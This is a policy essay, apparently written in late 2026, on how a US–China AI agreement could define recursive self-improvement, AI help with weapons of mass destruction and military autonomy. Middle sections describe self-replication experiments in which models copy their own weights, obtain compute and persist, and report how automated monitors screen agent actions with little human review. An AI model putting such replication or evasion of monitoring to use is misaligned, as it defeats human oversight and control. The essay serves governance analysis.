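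Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress. Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for acceleration, where AI makes progress substantially faster, and automation, where AI can do the work of a whole research team. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third edition of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company updated in April 2026.

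Company thresholds serve a different purpose from red lines. A company that crosses its own threshold must add security or testing or, in the extreme case, halt. It can also rewrite the threshold without asking anyone, whereas a treaty partner would object. But engineers wrote these thresholds with measurements in mind, which is a great advantage for negotiators. They come much closer than IDAIS's clause to an operational definition, one that names the observation people use to decide whether a term applies.

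The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is meant to pick out the extreme case, and four sources from 2026 describe it in four ways.

- For Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, it means a system able to design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously".
- Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, allows "little to no help from humans".
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires a loop, in which the improved version goes on to make further improvements. Its description doesn't mention human involvement at all.
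- National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* adds speed, with each generation of AI building the next "at ever faster speeds".

A laboratory where people sign off every step could therefore be recursively self-improving in the third sense but not the first. This difference matters in practice because the sources already disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening, though they are probably looking at much the same facts. Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet," while the Institute for Security and Technology sees the property "emerging in tangible ways" inside frontier companies.

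China's most relevant text came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drew it up with research bodies and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a sentence on self-improvement. In the English version, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes, AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. The committee calls for vigilance about whether the technology will come to move faster than people can foresee or control, or in a direction they did not expect. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants international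 limits on AI, and it collected the passage as evidence that China would talk about them.)

The Chinese phrase, 自我递归提升, is a technical term, not the everyday word for iteration. TC260 describes it as a trend that has already appeared, while Anthropic says "not there yet". They can both be right, because TC260 is describing a trend and Anthropic an end point. But if the two governments used the phrase in a prohibition without specifying which meaning they intended, a Chinese reader could say that laboratories were already in breach, and an American reader could say that none were close.

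TC260 also lists two of the milder activities, agent memory and synthetic training data (data that a model produced), as sources of faults. An agent's memory can become distorted or polluted, and poorly screened synthetic data can amplify errors until a model gets worse. So the committee apparently sees both as reliability problems, which suggests that China would not insist on treating agent memory or self-generated data as forbidden self-improvement.

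The sentence in the preface does not prohibit anything or set a threshold. The framework as a whole is guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they assess companies. TC260's first framework, from 2024, had already named self-replication as one of the ways AI might escape control. When warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China in September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the same risks.

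### One laboratory under four definitions

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much of its work AI does, so its figures make a good test. They come from three documents.

The first is *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic reported these figures itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and code volume is a poor measure of value because a verbose program can do the same job as a short one.

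The second is a post of 17 September introducing the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates R&D tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. AL5 is full autonomy, which according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* would mean the system finds a problem, works out what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without people.

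In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Mint notes that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The rise is large enough that some of it is surely real, but a treaty could not depend on a difference as small as that between 24% and 26%.

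The third document is the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September. In it, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

| Candidate definition: an AI system improves itself if it ... | Anthropic's evidence | Does the definition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| writes any code that goes into building a successor | Over 80% of merged code | Almost certainly |
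| leads at least a fifth of the developer's AI R&D | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Yes, since some time between February and August |
| causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress | None, according to the Opus 5.5 system card | No |
| designs and builds a successor with no human step | No fully autonomous work in any measured area | No |

The qualifier "almost certainly" is needed because merged code includes ordinary products as well as training software. The one-fifth threshold in the second definition is arbitrary. If it were one-third, Anthropic would have been in compliance in August.

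If these were prohibitions, the same company in the same month would have violated two and complied with the other two. A ban on any AI contribution would stop frontier development almost everywhere, and neither government would sign it. If the share of work that AI leads were limited, every laboratory would go up to the limit and then argue about how to rate the next task. A ban on successors built with no human step is easy to accept, since Anthropic doesn't claim to build them, but a company could satisfy it by having one person press a button.

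The doubling test is closest to what many people fear, which is progress too fast for institutions to follow. It is very hard to apply from outside, because an inspector would have to know how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Progress might double because a company bought more chips or hired better researchers. The test can also only be applied in hindsight, since by the time a doubling has lasted long enough to count as sustained, the faster research has already happened.

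The choice of definition reflects a disagreement about the danger. People who worry mainly about speed want a limit on acceleration and don't much mind how many humans are involved. Others worry that people will lose control over what they are building, so they object to removing humans from the process even if progress is slow. National Law Review reports one laboratory's warning that faults in a model's aims could compound from one generation to the next. IDAIS's clause addresses the second worry, and the companies' thresholds mostly address the first. Two governments that hadn't discussed which worry they shared would have trouble choosing a definition, and they might not notice why.

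### Why so much AI-written code has not doubled the pace

It may seem odd that Claude can write four-fifths of the code without doubling the speed of progress. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the explanation in 1967, for a different problem. Suppose that a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The work used to take one unit of time. Now the slow part takes 1 − p and the fast part takes p/s, so the overall speed-up is

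1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 40% of a laboratory's work ten times faster (these figures are invented), then p = 0.4 and s = 10. The rest of the work still takes 0.6 of the original time and the faster part takes 0.04, for a total of 0.64, so the overall speed-up is 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would only reach 1/0.6, or about 1.7. To double the overall pace, AI has to speed up more than half of the work.

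AlphaEvolve similarly made one operation 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. That implies the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the total.

AI writing 80% of the code does not mean that p = 0.8 in the formula. The share p refers to time spent before AI arrived, and researchers spend much of their time on other things, such as choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. Checking the code also takes time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

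Review makes the speed-up smaller than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the slow part stays the same size. If extra review raised the slow part in the illustration from 0.6 to 0.7, the speed-up would drop to about 1.35. But the formula also leaves out some gains, because it covers only a fixed amount of work done faster, and AI agents can run experiments that were too tedious for anyone to attempt before.

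Acceleration could arrive suddenly, which is a problem for negotiators. Even perfect AI can at most double the pace of work while people still do half of it by hand, but the maximum rises to tenfold once they do only a tenth. Developers might therefore stay within a limit on acceleration for a long time and then exceed it within a few months. The Decoder summarises three futures that Anthropic considers. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, where Anthropic places itself today, AI makes small companies vastly more productive while humans keep control of the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement. A company could move from the second to the third without taking any single step that looked like a breach.

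### Self-replication at Fudan

Researchers have already claimed once that AI crossed one of these lines. In December 2024, nine months after the IDAIS meeting, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper whose title says that frontier AI systems have "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

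The team connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on the computer that stored the model's files. They told the model to replicate itself and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running on the machine at the end. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. In March 2025 the group reported a larger test in which 11 of 32 systems succeeded, some of them built on much smaller models.

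The disagreement was mainly about what these results meant. The Fudan team pointed out that OpenAI and Google had rated the self-replication risk of their own flagship models as low, although weaker models could evidently replicate themselves. Sceptics replied that the test left out everything difficult. Copying files between folders and starting a program is routine work for a computer administrator. A system that escaped from a real company would have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, find and pay for powerful computers, and keep running after somebody noticed.

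Both sides had a point, largely because of how the red line is worded. IDAIS's sentence uses the word "copy" without specifying a destination, so a copy on the same machine fits it literally. The sentence also limits what a system is *able* to do, which makes a laboratory demonstration relevant even though no system had escaped. But it covers only copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers had ordered the models to replicate, which was arguably approval. They had also supplied the software and put the weights within reach, which looks a lot like assistance. On that reading, the systems did not cross the red line, although they had shown an ability that would let them cross it.

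The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took the more demanding view and split the problem into parts. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and staying in operation. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, but it did so in only nine families on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and extract weights from systems with simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and making copies that lasted.

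By December 2025 the institute was reporting that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and passing most of the steps separately is easier than completing them all in sequence while people try to stop the model. Still, the objection that models can only copy files on their own machine was already weak by then, and has weakened since. The institute's method is more useful to a drafter than its results, because it shows that "self-replication" became testable once someone had listed its steps.

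### A wording to try

A clause on self-improvement could borrow the human approval from IDAIS and attach it to something more definite than "improve". The best candidate is probably the training run, the period in which a developer uses a large number of chips to set a model's weights. A run has a beginning, a plan and a bill, and most of the improvements that matter pass through one. How outsiders could check on such runs is a separate problem. The clause might read:

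> No developer may begin training a general-purpose AI model above the agreed size until a named person, with authority to refuse, has approved that run in writing. The approver must first receive a record of which parts of the plan, code and data AI systems produced. Each approval covers one run and lapses if the plan changes materially. No AI system may give the approval, and none may place its weights on computers outside the developer's control without separate approval. Continued training of a released model on its own outputs counts as training, but notes that an agent keeps for later use do not.

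This wording deliberately allows an AI system to write all the code and run all the experiments, provided that a person decides whether the next model gets built. It would not slow anybody down much, so those who worry mainly about speed would also need a limit on acceleration, with the difficulties described above. Anthropic's published figures do not show whether it would have complied in August 2026, because they measure how much of the work AI does and not who authorised each training run.

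The clause would not cover improvements made without training. Voyager got better this way, and a developer could raise a system's abilities a good deal by giving it better tools, longer memory or more copies of itself to work with. Extending the clause to surrounding software would bring in thousands of small changes a day, and approval would soon become automatic.

The weakest point, though, is the approval, because the draft text requires only one signature. But a single signature is easy to check, and it gives investigators somebody to question afterwards. National Law Review recommends financial regulation as a model, because regulators have long required financial firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. A named person who might lose a career over a bad decision will presumably read more carefully than a committee would.

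But a signature alone does not prove that a person oversaw the work. National Law Review also observes that most rules on AI oversight assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene, and Anthropic's figures suggest how hard that has become. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the billion or more that Anthropic analysed. A second system, which Mint describes as automated too, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people saw perhaps one transcript in every one to two million.

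That may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, since the 50 cases are the most serious and nobody could read the rest. But it means the person who approves the next training run would be approving work that hardly anyone had looked at. The record of AI contributions that the clause requires would be far too long to read, so the approver would rely on a summary, quite possibly one written by Claude.

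The governments could make the signature harder to give. They could require that a second person, who doesn't report to the first, examine a sample of the work that AI led, and that both have a minimum number of days to do it. They could also ask developers to keep a record of runs that an approver refused or sent back. If an approver had refused nothing in two years, the work may simply have been good, but the other government would be entitled to ask. Each of these conditions would take up the developer's time, and the sample would have to grow as AI systems took over more of the work. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on its size, they would have only the single signature, and each would have to decide how far to trust the other side's signatures.

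## When has an AI system helped to design a weapon?

Governments can apply a clause on self-improvement by asking who approved the decision to start a training run. Help with a weapon seldom involves such a clear decision. A student may ask a model to explain a reaction from a chemistry textbook, and a defence laboratory may have the same model read ten thousand papers overnight. The model's output could contribute to a weapon in either case, and neither request looks unusual at the time. If two governments agreed that no AI system may help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, every popular chatbot might break the rule daily under a broad definition of "help", while no system would ever break it under a narrow enough one.

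"Help" leaves at least five matters open:

- who receives it, since a novice, a group of trained scientists and a state need very different things
- whether the weapon is one that people have made before or a new one
- which stage of the work it concerns, from the first idea through production to use
- what the recipient could have managed without it, using a library, a search engine or an older AI model
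- whether the helper has to know, or intend, what the help is for

### "Assist" in three treaties

Each of the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction already has an assistance clause, an article that forbids helping others to do what the treaty bans. The wording of the biological convention below comes from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*.

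| Treaty | Who makes the promise | Whom they may not "assist, encourage or induce" | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | The five recognised nuclear powers | "any non-nuclear-weapon State" | "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, or gain control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | Every party | "any State, group of States or international organizations" | "manufacture or otherwise acquire" the banned agents, weapons and equipment |
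| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | Every party | "anyone" | Any activity that the convention forbids to its parties |

All three clauses add "in any way", and none defines "assist" or sets a minimum. Read literally, they would cover a single useful telephone call.

The clauses differ most over who may not receive help. The nuclear treaty allows the United States to help Britain design warheads, as it has done under a 1958 agreement, because Britain already has nuclear weapons. The biological convention bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but its assistance clause lists only states and their organisations, which seems to leave out terrorist groups. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes the clause as covering "anyone". That is wider than the treaty's wording, but the parties have declared at review conferences that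 the article covers recipients below the level of the state. They widened the clause by agreeing how to read it, without amending it, and the United States and China could do the same with an AI agreement.

None of the clauses uses the word "design". Someone who supplies a design has surely assisted manufacture if the weapon is then made, but it is less clear what they have done if nobody uses the design. AI models produce text and calculations, so much of their help comes early in a weapon's development, and a new clause should specify whether help at that stage counts.

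These treaties also bind governments, not the companies that develop AI. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the United States and China voted for in 2004, bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors seeking such weapons and requires states to have domestic laws against helping them. If a private company's model helped a terrorist, other countries would therefore mostly accuse the company's government of failing to prevent the help, and rarely of giving it.

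### How direct, and how knowing

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, adopted a general rule on assistance. Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible if it "aids or assists" another state in breaking international law, does so "with knowledge of the circumstances", and would itself have broken the law by doing the same thing. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the rule binds all states as customary law. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) explains why lawyers still disagree about how to apply it.

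They disagree about how direct the help must be. According to the Commission's official commentary, help need not have been essential if it "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act, but under a later paragraph it may have contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan thinks the first phrase should prevail. In one of her examples, a state lets another country's aircraft refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack. That is probably a significant contribution, because the attack would have been much harder without the base. In another, a state gives ten jeeps to a neighbour's traffic police, which frees the neighbour's other jeeps for use in human rights abuses, but the connection between the gift and the abuses is probably too remote.

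AI systems can give both kinds of help. Solving the problem a weapons team is stuck on is something like lending the airbase. If a model instead writes the team's progress reports, so that the scientists have more time in the laboratory, its help is closer to the jeeps. The IDAIS scientists' word "substantially" would presumably cover the first case and exclude the second, but most real assistance will fall between them.

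Lawyers also disagree about what the helping state must know or intend. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary requires that the helping state "intended" to facilitate the wrongful act. Moynihan reports general agreement that near-certainty counts as knowledge. The Netherlands proposed adding that a state is responsible if it "should have known", but the Commission did not adopt this. Like the Dutch proposal, the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) include constructive knowledge, treating a state that "knew or should have known" as having the required knowledge.

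An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users can be fairly sure that a few of them mean harm, but it doesn't know which ones. If the law requires actual knowledge of a particular wrong, the developer will almost never be responsible. It also has a reason not to test its models for dangerous abilities, because the results would give it that knowledge. A "should have known" standard removes that incentive but leads to arguments over what a careful developer would have found. An AI clause could avoid both problems by requiring the tests.

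Article 16 applies only after the wrongful act has happened, and its text covers only help that one state gives another. Just Security raises the question of whether it also covers a state's help to an armed group. Governments want to prevent AI-assisted weapon design, and they mostly associate the danger with terrorists, so they would need a rule that applies earlier and covers more recipients.

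### Wordings written for AI

Existing rules for AI settle the five open matters differently. The table compares IDAIS's red line with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the thresholds Anthropic applied in June 2026.

| Wording | Who receives the help | Weapon and stage | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | "actors" | Design of weapons of mass destruction | "substantially increase the ability" | Not stated |
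| SB 53 | Anyone | "creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | "expert-level assistance" | Public information from sources other than AI models of this type |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful" help | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Development of a highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production cycle without human intervention | Enough to make it possible | Not stated |
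| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | New chemical or biological weapons, from design to use | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |

Official Chinese guidance covers a different set of weapons. TC260's second safety framework, from September 2025, listed loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk of AI. None of the wordings above includes missiles, and the company thresholds also leave out nuclear weapons.

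SB 53 uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" to define "catastrophic risk", but doesn't forbid such assistance. The definition also requires that the model materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not define "expert-level". The phrase describes the quality of the help, whereas IDAIS's "increase the ability" describes its effect on the recipient, so SB 53's wording would cover expert advice that a novice couldn't follow.

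The companies avoid part of this problem by specifying both who receives the help and what kind of weapon it is for. Each has a lower threshold for helping beginners with known weapons and a higher one for helping capable people with new weapons. But the thresholds rely on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", so each company still has to judge how much help is enough.

### Claude Mythos 5 near the line

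Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, shows how much the answer depends on the threshold chosen. The two products share weights. Fable 5 is open to the public, with filters that pass sensitive biology questions to an older model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

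The strongest evidence for crossing came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using AI, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all the teams that had one, which suggests the model had made up for the missing knowledge. Expert graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, though, and nobody tried the plans outside the exercise.

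Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic decided that the model could not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", although replacement "may now be possible in a few areas". CB-2 does not specify how many areas are enough, so even this fairly detailed definition required judgment to apply.

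A different wording would probably have led to a different verdict on the same evidence. Anthropic wrote that the model could likely speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That very likely meets IDAIS's wording, "substantially increase the ability of actors". CB-2 depends on whether the model can *replace* a rare expert, and a team can gain a great deal from a model that can't. Several of Anthropic's reviewers also said the model had done work that they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant, so at least some of its assistance was expert-level in SB 53's sense.

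Anthropic added new biology filters to Fable 5 even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A company can choose to act when a model comes close to a threshold, but a government that had promised in a treaty only to stay below CB-2 would have had no obligation to act in June. In September, Anthropic judged that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the threshold either, again with "some uncertainty".

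The two products also make it unclear whether "AI system" refers to the weights or to what users can reach. Fable 5 could satisfy a ban that covers only the finished product. If the ban covers what the weights can do, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 either both comply or both violate it. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Under a clause that covered only the product, a model would count as safe until such a theft occurred.

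### Measuring uplift

These wordings all try to capture uplift, which is how much more likely an actor is to succeed at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative available without it. If p₁ is the chance of success with the system and p₀ the chance without it, uplift can be a ratio or a difference:

ratio = p₁ / p₀

difference = p₁ − p₀

An agreement can cover different cases depending on whether it measures help by the relative or the absolute increase in someone's chance of success. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of finishing a dangerous project from 0.1% to 1%, and an expert group's chance from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance rises tenfold but by only 0.9 percentage points, while the experts' chance rises by 20 points but by a factor of only 1.5. A rule against doubling anyone's chance would be broken only in the novice's case, and a rule against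 adding ten percentage points only in the experts'.

The danger also depends on how many people try. The model would add 0.9 expected successes among 100 such novices and 0.6 among three such expert groups. Both numbers also leave out time. With the model's help, a team that would have succeeded anyway may succeed a year sooner.

The answer also depends on p₀, the chance without the system. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described uplift as information or advice that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources". If those sources include rival AI models, each company can truthfully report that its new model adds little, even if the total uplift rises from one release to the next. OpenAI's High threshold prevents this by using 2021 as a fixed baseline, and SB 53 does so by excluding other AI models from the comparison. But a fixed date becomes artificial, because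 once a dangerous ability is freely available, keeping one more company from offering it protects hardly anybody.

Researchers know more about how AI affects novices than experts, because novices are easy to recruit and start with almost no skill, while experts are few and already good at the work. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise.

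### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public measurement, from a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

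The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, with an uplift of 0.79 as a ratio, or minus 1.4 percentage points as a difference. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost equal. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

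Hong and colleagues then used a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks. It gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

| If the agreement forbids ... | The test would be | Would the mid-2025 models have broken it? |
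|---|---|---|
| any help | A ratio above 1 | Probably, on the pooled estimate, although the raw completion rates point the other way |
| significant help | Either statistical significance or a benefit large enough to matter | Not statistically. In practice it is arguable, since the AI group finished one task about six days sooner |
| help that at least doubles success | A ratio of 2 or more | Probably not, but the trial can't rule it out |

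If the uncertainty around 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the reported 85.5%, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true effect was a doubling or more. Negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as compliance. They should also be careful with the word "significant". Statisticians use it for a result that chance would rarely produce, while lawyers use it for a contribution that matters, so a small effect can be significant to a statistician but not to a lawyer.

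The trial was also too small to settle the matter even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they estimate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a sign that AI may have helped people make progress even if they did not finish.

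Its findings are even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. AI companies have since released much more capable models, and people have become more practised at using them. Participants in the trial had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

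But newer models have not necessarily pushed the figure past two. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology knowledge where experts average 0.22, but a high score doesn't establish real-world help. The leading models of 2025 already beat experts on tests of this kind, yet novices who used them completed the core sequence no more often than novices who didn't. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial with 2025 models also measured hands-on work by beginners, so it has little bearing on IDAIS's clause, which concerns design, or on the well-resourced teams that worried Anthropic in June.

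### Whose weapons?

American officials usually describe the danger as other people's weapons, as Bessent did in May when he spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Neither government has offered to keep AI out of its own weapons programmes. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by scientists from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. China publishes much less about such work, but its laboratories probably use AI too. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

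IDAIS's term "actors" has no such exception. Read literally, it would forbid a model from helping Los Alamos with warheads as well as from helping a terrorist, and neither government would sign that. A clause covering only non-state groups would be much easier to agree on, but it would permit help to a third country's secret weapons programme.

The difficulty is limited, because both governments have already renounced biological and chemical weapons. A clause forbidding AI help with those weapons to everyone, including the two governments, would not take away anything either officially wants. Both would still want to allow protective research, such as work on vaccines, which the biological convention's test of purpose permits. Only nuclear weapons need an exception for a party's own arsenal, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has contained one since 1968.

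Other countries may resent another rule that powerful countries write for everyone else, and Bessent's remarks in May will not have reassured them. He told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

### A draft clause

A clause could combine the treaties' broad ban on assistance with a test that developers must run before release:

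> Neither party shall use an AI system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use or supply one, to help design, produce or deliver a biological or chemical weapon. The same applies to nuclear weapons, except for a party's work on its own arsenal. Before giving outsiders access to a frontier model, its developer must test the model with its safeguards switched off. The model gives material help if, on agreed harmless tasks, it at least doubles the success rate of people with basic technical training, compared with the best tools available on an agreed past date. It also gives material help if trained teams using it match specialists working without it. The developer may supply a model that gives material help only to vetted users, or behind safeguards that withhold the help, and may not publish its weights. Not knowing what a particular user intended is no defence.

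The first paragraph covers deliberate misuse and needs no threshold. The second applies when nobody intends harm but a model would make it much easier. It sets separate tests for novices and trained teams because no single number suits both. Testing without safeguards measures what the weights themselves can do. The mid-2025 models would probably have passed the test for novices. Mythos 5 might well have failed the test for trained teams, and its developer could then have released it much as Anthropic did.

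The ban on publishing weights would affect Chinese companies more than American ones. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep their strongest ones closed. Beijing could fairly suspect that Washington had found a technical-sounding way to restrain its competitors, and joint testing of models would only partly ease that suspicion.

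The doubling is the weakest point because it is hard to test for. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, which took eight weeks to run and was published six months later. Two of the companies released newer models during the trial.

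Easier tasks would allow a smaller trial, but they can make the threshold impossible to reach. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, and no model can double that rate. For such tasks, the parties could instead limit the increase in the success rate to, say, 15 percentage points, but they would then have to agree on whom to count. AI added 13.5 points on that task among everyone who started the trial, which is within that limit, but 17.2 points among those who attended nearly all the sessions, which exceeds it.

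## When is a military system autonomous?

Whether a military system is autonomous depends on what the people around it do while it is running. The same air-defence battery may wait for an officer's order in the morning and fire by itself in the afternoon. This makes autonomy harder to test in advance than a model's help with a weapon, which a developer can measure before releasing the model. In Bessent's account of Shenzhen, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and people should be "involved". This wording leaves open which actions count as major, which people should be involved, and what they have to do.

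### Bessent's sentence, word by word

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the rank of the officer who must approve, or the risk of a wider war. One torpedo fired at an aircraft carrier is minor by number of weapons but could be major by risk of a wider war. If a thousand drones each attack one vehicle, no single attack is major, but together they plainly are. A definition therefore has to specify the unit being judged, such as the shot, the mission or the campaign.

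"Military action" is also hard to define. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyberspace capabilities, so American officials are used to treating automated cyberattacks separately. The CIA is a civilian agency, but it has flown armed drones. Many of China's confrontations at sea involve its coast guard, which answers to the Central Military Commission, but Beijing calls that work law enforcement.

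Bessent also spoke of "SI", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. But some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. His sentence might cover a gun that uses a neural network, but it wouldn't cover one that does the same job by following fixed rules written in the 1970s.

"Involved" is the loosest word, because people can take part at several moments.

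| Moment | What a person does | What software may still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and lawyers decide which kinds of target the system may attack | Everything after somebody switches it on |
| Authorisation | A commander orders an operation and sets its area and duration | Find, choose and strike each target |
| Target selection | An officer picks out a particular tank or column of tanks | Plan the approach, time the shot and home in |
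| Engagement | An operator gives the order to fire | Guide the munition |
| Power to abort | An operator watches and can stop the attack | Everything, unless the operator reacts in time |

Anyone who does one of these things is involved. Bessent's last version, that no major operation should be "launched" without a human, seems to concern authorisation alone. No government today starts a major operation without somebody ordering it, so on that reading the understanding forbids almost nothing that either side does. It would have some value because it would rule out a system that retaliated by itself, but it would still allow software to choose every target for a month after one order from a president.

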